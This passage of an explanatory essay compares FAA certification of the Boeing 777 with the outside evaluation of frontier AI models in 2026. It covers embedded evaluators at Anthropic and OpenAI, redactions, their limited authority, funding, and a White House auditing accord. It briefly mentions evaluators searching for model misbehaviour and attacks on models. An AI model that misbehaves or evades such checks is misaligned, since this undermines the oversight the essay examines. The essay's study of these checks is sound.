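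Each model is also in use for only a short time. A month of heavy use produces plenty of conversations, but attackers have only that month to find weaknesses and customers to invent new uses. At the rate of improvement METR reports, time horizons almost quadruple in seven months, so a record gathered over that period would partly cover work that people no longer give to the best models.

These replies are stronger for some kinds of failure than for others. For common mistakes that a grader can reliably recognise, large tests followed by a limited release could give a developer better statistical evidence than the FAA had about the 777's engines. The same process gives much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, unusual situations and abilities new to the model.

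### Who can demand repairs

The FAA could refuse to approve the 777, approve it for shorter diversions, order airlines to modify it, or withdraw its approval later. The closest equivalent for AI is in Europe, where the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer that refuses. The United States has relied on agreements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced its accord with six AI companies in September 2026, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them.

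Boeing had to submit the 777 to testing in order to sell it, but an AI company can decline a voluntary check. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

Within weeks, though, Anthropic let other outsiders see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

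In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months.

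| | FAA board for the 777 | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it | The regulator | The developer | The developer |
| What it can examine | All reported problems that could affect ETOPS safety | Internal systems, with employee-like access | Models, records and staff within an agreed scope |
| What the public can learn | Little of the test data | Conclusions, with some evidence redacted | Published findings, with possible redactions |
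| Power over approval or release | Could recommend refusal, delay or a lower limit | None announced | None announced |

The evaluators' one advantage over the FAA's board is that they can tell the public what they think of the evidence, though their right to publish has been contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could make public, because they feared for their trade secrets.

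METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of the compromise. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR was at least able to disclose that evidence had been redacted and how far its conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know that they are trusting METR's judgement, which is better than not knowing but falls well short of what Cotra wants.

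OpenAI gives its assessors less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that assessors could not read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

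Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations but does not think it fulfils Altman's promise. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An FAA inspector also depended on Boeing for much of the data, but could hold up the approval until Boeing supplied it.

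Apollo's assessment would also be much smaller than the FAA's. Six people working 160 hours a month for four months would put in 3,840 hours, about 3 per cent of the 120,000 hours that FAA staff reportedly spent on the 777. The difference is partly due to scope, because the FAA was certifying a whole aircraft and Apollo has four claims to assess. But six people is still a small team for a company whose models can change during the visit.

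The blogger SE Gyges thinks such arrangements provide no meaningful check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also questions METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has been willing to say that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because even though the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's staff, Boeing could not dismiss the FAA.

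Paying for evaluation is another difficulty. In September, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to provide evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and there is no settled way to fund it. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

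The White House accord will extend outside auditing to companies that have done less of it. On 3 December 2026 the government's AI task force and the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed that each company would form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the date carries no penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. By contrast, the FAA published its conditions for the 777 a year before it approved the aircraft, so the FAA's board knew what Boeing had to show.
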